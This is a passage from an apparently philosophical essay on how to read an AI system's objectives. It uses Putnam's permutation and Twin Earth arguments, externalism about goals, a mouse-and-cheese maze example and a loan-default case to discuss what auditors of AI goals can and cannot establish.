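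Lewis thought this reply missed the point. He meant that an interpretation is correct only if it actually meets the condition about causes or natural properties. He wasn't proposing to add a sentence stating that condition to the theory and then look for any interpretation that made the sentence true. Suppose a wire in the grid connects a sensor in the top right to the lamp marked "B has cheese". The wire would still lead to the top right even if someone reinterpreted a researcher's note about it.

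Putnam could still fairly ask why causation settles what words refer to, when countless other relations also connect words to things. But the lack of an agreed answer doesn't show that nothing settles reference. If it did, it would also be unclear what Putnam's own argument was about, since one can reinterpret "sentence" and "true" too. His question does show that nobody can write a theory of reference in words that are immune to reinterpretation. But this is true of every text, including a report on an AI's goals, and it doesn't make any of them false.

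### Identical networks, different targets

Theories that appeal to causes or history are forms of externalism, the view that what a state is about depends partly on things outside the system. Cappelen and Dever compare this to the value of money. Studying the threads and atoms of a banknote would not reveal what makes it valuable, because its value comes from how people use it.

In his best-known argument for externalism, from 1975, Putnam imagines a planet called Twin Earth that is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750, before anyone could tell the two apart, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth both ask for "water". Everything relevant inside their heads is the same, but the man on Earth is asking for H₂O and his double for XYZ.

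Rajcic and Søgaard apply externalism to goals. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They also mention a therapist who tells a client that she is really searching for recognition. They conclude that an agent's internal states need not completely encode its goal, because the environment partly defines it.

Suppose two mice have exactly the same weights by coincidence. The only yellow thing in the first mouse's training mazes was cheese, and in the second's it was soap. An externalist can say that the first mouse wants cheese and the second wants soap. But if we put them in identical mazes that contain both, they will make the same moves. Once we know the weights, knowing the training history doesn't help us predict what the mice will do in a given maze. The history may still affect what counts as a mistake. If both mice run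 to the soap, the externalist can say that the first has made an error and the second has got what it wanted.

The present environment also affects what an AI brings about. An AI that follows the instruction "fill the tank with water" will fill it with H₂O on Earth and with XYZ on Twin Earth. A complete record of its weights and activations is therefore not enough to state its objective in terms of what it will bring about. Chalmers's proposed log of a system's goals allows for this, because it can draw on facts about the system's surroundings.

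### The auditor's own concepts

An auditor who investigates an AI's objective uses her own concepts twice, once to describe the system and once to describe the world in which she tests it. Cappelen and Dever have an example that shows why this matters. A programmer trains a network to predict which borrowers will default on their loans, then retrains it to minimise the money the bank loses. Suppose the original version missed two defaults of £50,000 each, and the new version misses ten defaults of £1,000 each. The network now misses five times as many defaults, but it has cut the bank's losses from £100,000 to £10,000. An auditor who thinks only in terms of defaults will report that the network has got worse.

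In the last stage of the story, the programmer trains the network on the bank's overall financial health, and the bank's chief executive asks what the network looks for in an application. "Loans that will improve the bank's finances" is a poor answer because it explains why the network looks for certain features without saying what they are. If a human adviser gave that answer, we would think he was hiding his method. The features the network looks for may not match any concept the programmer or the chief executive has.

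An auditor can get evidence that she is missing a concept before she knows what it is. Suppose she has no concept of colour and has concluded that a mouse wants cheese. If someone puts a yellow gem in the maze and the mouse runs to it, she can see that her prediction failed without knowing anything about colour. She still doesn't know which concept she lacks, but she has a reason to look for one. If nobody ever puts a yellow gem in the maze, she may never find out that she is missing a concept.

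Successful predictions and interventions therefore answer the strong form of the comparison objection. An auditor who says "yellow" will predict the mouse's moves better than one who says "cheese", and both auditors can see this. Their concepts determine which tests they think of, but not how the tests turn out. The modest claim remains true, because every test relies on some concepts and leaves others out. Testing with a wider range of objects reduces this problem but never removes it.

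Testing predictions cannot answer the permutation argument, because the relabelled description of the grid gives the same prediction as the ordinary one for every possible experiment. The meaning of "moving the cheese to B" changes along with everything else. The argument is also harmless in practice, because two descriptions that match on every possible outcome also match on which outcomes satisfy the goal. An auditor can therefore safely use the ordinary description, as long as she uses it consistently.

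What a system's states represent matters when people give it instructions. Cappelen and Dever describe an argument about this between a philosopher and Alfred, an imaginary sceptic who is building a self-driving car. Alfred thinks it never matters as long as the system behaves well. When his pedestrian detector beeps, he cares only whether the driver swerves, not whether the beep means "pedestrian". The philosopher replies that passengers have to tell a car where to go, so its internal states have to stand for the places they mean. Similarly, people who give an AI a rule such as "never deceive the user" need its category of deception to match theirs in situations that nobody has tested. Its past behaviour is good evidence of a match only if those situations resemble the ones in the tests.
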